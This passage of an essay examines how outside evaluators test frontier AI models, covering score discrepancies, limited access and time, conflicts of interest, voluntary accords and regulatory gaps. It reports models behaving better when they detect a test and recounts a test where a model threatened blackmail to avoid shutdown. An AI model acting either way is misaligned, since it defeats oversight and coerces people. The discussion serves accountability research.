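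A score of 10% on Epoch AI's 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 had been in the earlier set of 180 that OpenAI may have used, the score on that set would have been only 16%. The choice of problems therefore can't explain the whole gap between Epoch AI's score and OpenAI's, and chance is very unlikely to. The rest must come from the harness, the computation or the model, and a rerun can't separate these. Separating them would take OpenAI's own records, so access to all the data remains useful even when anyone can rerun the test.

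OpenAI's December claim may have been accurate for the system it tested. The damage came from readers assuming they would be able to use that system.

A rerun can also confirm a developer's results, as when the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores. Many small gaps between a developer's score and an outside score can be explained by chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so an outside score of 87% wouldn't contradict the original result.

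Outside evaluators can test a model on questions its developer has never seen, which the developer can't easily do itself. ISED recommends that evaluators keep a large part of each benchmark private, because companies could train later models on published questions or on new ones generated from them. A high score on the public part and a low score on the private part would suggest such training.

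Rerunning a safety test can also miss problems, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and some behave better as a result. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders therefore need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument holds regardless, because a second evaluator who runs the same test will repeat the first one's mistake if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

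### Who the evaluators depend on

SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how little time an outside evaluator can get. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed all of this.

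Four days is also short by the UK AI Security Institute's standards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which institute staff wrote before it took its present name in 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that include manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming or an uplift study can take several weeks. An evaluator with four days could run the automated tests but would have little time to question the results.

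*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access, information and time as common problems for outside evaluators. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the same problems for METR, Apollo Research and the American government's testing centre.

The evaluators differ in who pays them and what they can do:

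- METR tests unreleased models, and companies give it free use of their products. It told readers that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their staff, and that it chooses its own methods. It also disclosed that some of the people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.
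- The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't need a developer's money. It does work with companies to test models before release, and it can draw on the government's knowledge of security threats.
- Epoch AI runs public models on its own harness and publishes the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and answers, and Epoch AI had agreed not to disclose OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement. It still published the lower o3 score four months later.
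- ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, keeps its official test questions private and publishes the results itself. It sees how a model performs on those questions, but that doesn't tell it what the developer tried beforehand.

METR's arrangement shows that an evaluator's freedom to choose its methods is separate from its freedom to publish. A company could let an evaluator choose all its tests and still delay the report. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt this, but readers can't check what the report would have contained if OpenAI had not had the right to approve it. SecureBio's rule that developers may not redact unfavourable findings gives readers more assurance.

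Evaluators who work without a developer's agreement can publish what they like, but they may lack legal protection. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop that year where participants called for legal "safe harbors" for these evaluators. Software security already has legal protections and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

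### The promises of September 2026

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR described this as the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Sam Altman said OpenAI was interested in a similar arrangement.

Employee-like access could give a reviewer the two powers that AI evaluators usually lack. Someone inside the company could see which benchmarks the team ran and dropped, how many variants it tested, and whether it tried harder to get high scores for the launch table than on the weapons tests. Whether Accenture has these powers depends on the terms of its access, including what its staff may ask for and whether they may publish without Anthropic's approval.

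Under a separate business relationship, Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, and a damaging report could make those tools harder to sell. The two companies' press releases did not address this conflict. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred the reporters to the press releases. ISED would have evaluators disclose this kind of tie, though it doesn't mean that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient with Anthropic. In October, Aswad (2026) was still asking in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

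In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. That wording would cover both an evaluator with all four powers and one who reads a safety policy once a year. Readers will learn more from the first published reports than from the accord, particularly if the reports list what the evaluators asked for and what the company refused.

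European law goes further on paper. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the model for the evaluation. The Act doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators routinely, though NPR reports that it recommends this for large developers. The EU's code of practice for such models asks for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice, so a company and its evaluator could easily disagree about whether four days was appropriate.

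The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, but the US government has not published its framework for evaluating frontier AI models. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records, sued for them and received 132 pages, which in his view revealed the framework only "very partly". There may be good security reasons to hide the tests themselves, but if the government clears a model under secret criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the comparator was demanding or the threshold was low.

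### Cost, secrecy, capture and a shortage of reviewers

Full outside testing of every model would be slow and expensive. The UK institute therefore starts with automated tests and adds more intensive ones only if the results are surprising or worrying. This saves money, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous capability, nobody runs the more intensive ones. The institute acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how far results from one tier of tests can substitute for results from the next.

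Reviewers could check launch tables with less work by sampling rows at random. If a developer publishes 40 rows and 4 of them compare results from different set-ups, a reviewer who picks 10 rows at random and examines the records behind them has a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. The developer must not know beforehand which rows will be picked, and the reviewer must be free to report any problems, so that the developer has a reason to get all 40 rows right.

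Security can justify limiting who sees certain details, but it doesn't justify skipping review. ISED suggests that the public get the methods, results and uncertainty, while trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material under controls, and developers can get the details of any weakness they need to fix. Similarly, in the AstraZeneca trial, the board saw confidential data, and the public could understand the objection without seeing it.

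Capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the company it reviews, is harder to prevent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* thinks critics make too much of people moving between evaluators and AI companies, because expertise is rare and the same thing happens in financial regulation. The commenter is more concerned that evaluators who speak out could lose their access to models. That does seem the more serious problem, because friendships may soften a report but losing access would end an evaluator's work on unreleased models. METR's own disclosure suggests that this pressure exists.

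A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, since companies could no longer punish criticism by cutting off an evaluator's access to their models. Evaluators would also have less reason to please their next client if developers paid into a common fund and somebody else assigned the evaluators. Neither change would guarantee good work. The FDA has legal powers that AI evaluators lack, yet medical journals still gave doctors a distorted account of the drugs it had approved.

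There are also few people to do the work. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom campaigns for independent verification bodies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, expects anyone with enough expertise to have had contact with the companies. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If several companies release models in the same month, the same few teams have to evaluate them all.

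Even a well-staffed evaluator can't certify that a model is safe. The UK institute considered the science too young for that. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, warns that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Mallen still thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue long-term goals.

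Outside evaluators and academics can also design bad tests. In July 2025, the UK institute criticised published studies of "scheming", in which researchers look for models that secretly work against their users. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of the studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led to exaggerated interpretations. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Much of the press coverage left out that the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to elicit blackmail. The researchers replied that they had meant to show what a model could do under pressure, not how often it would do it.

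An evaluator that wants attention or funding may gain from an alarming result, just as a developer gains from a reassuring one, so both should publish their plans and all their runs. Academics and civil society groups could then do part of the reviewing, as Anka Reuel suggested to NPR, without waiting for a company to give them access. Anyone who read the scheming studies, for example, could see that control conditions were missing.
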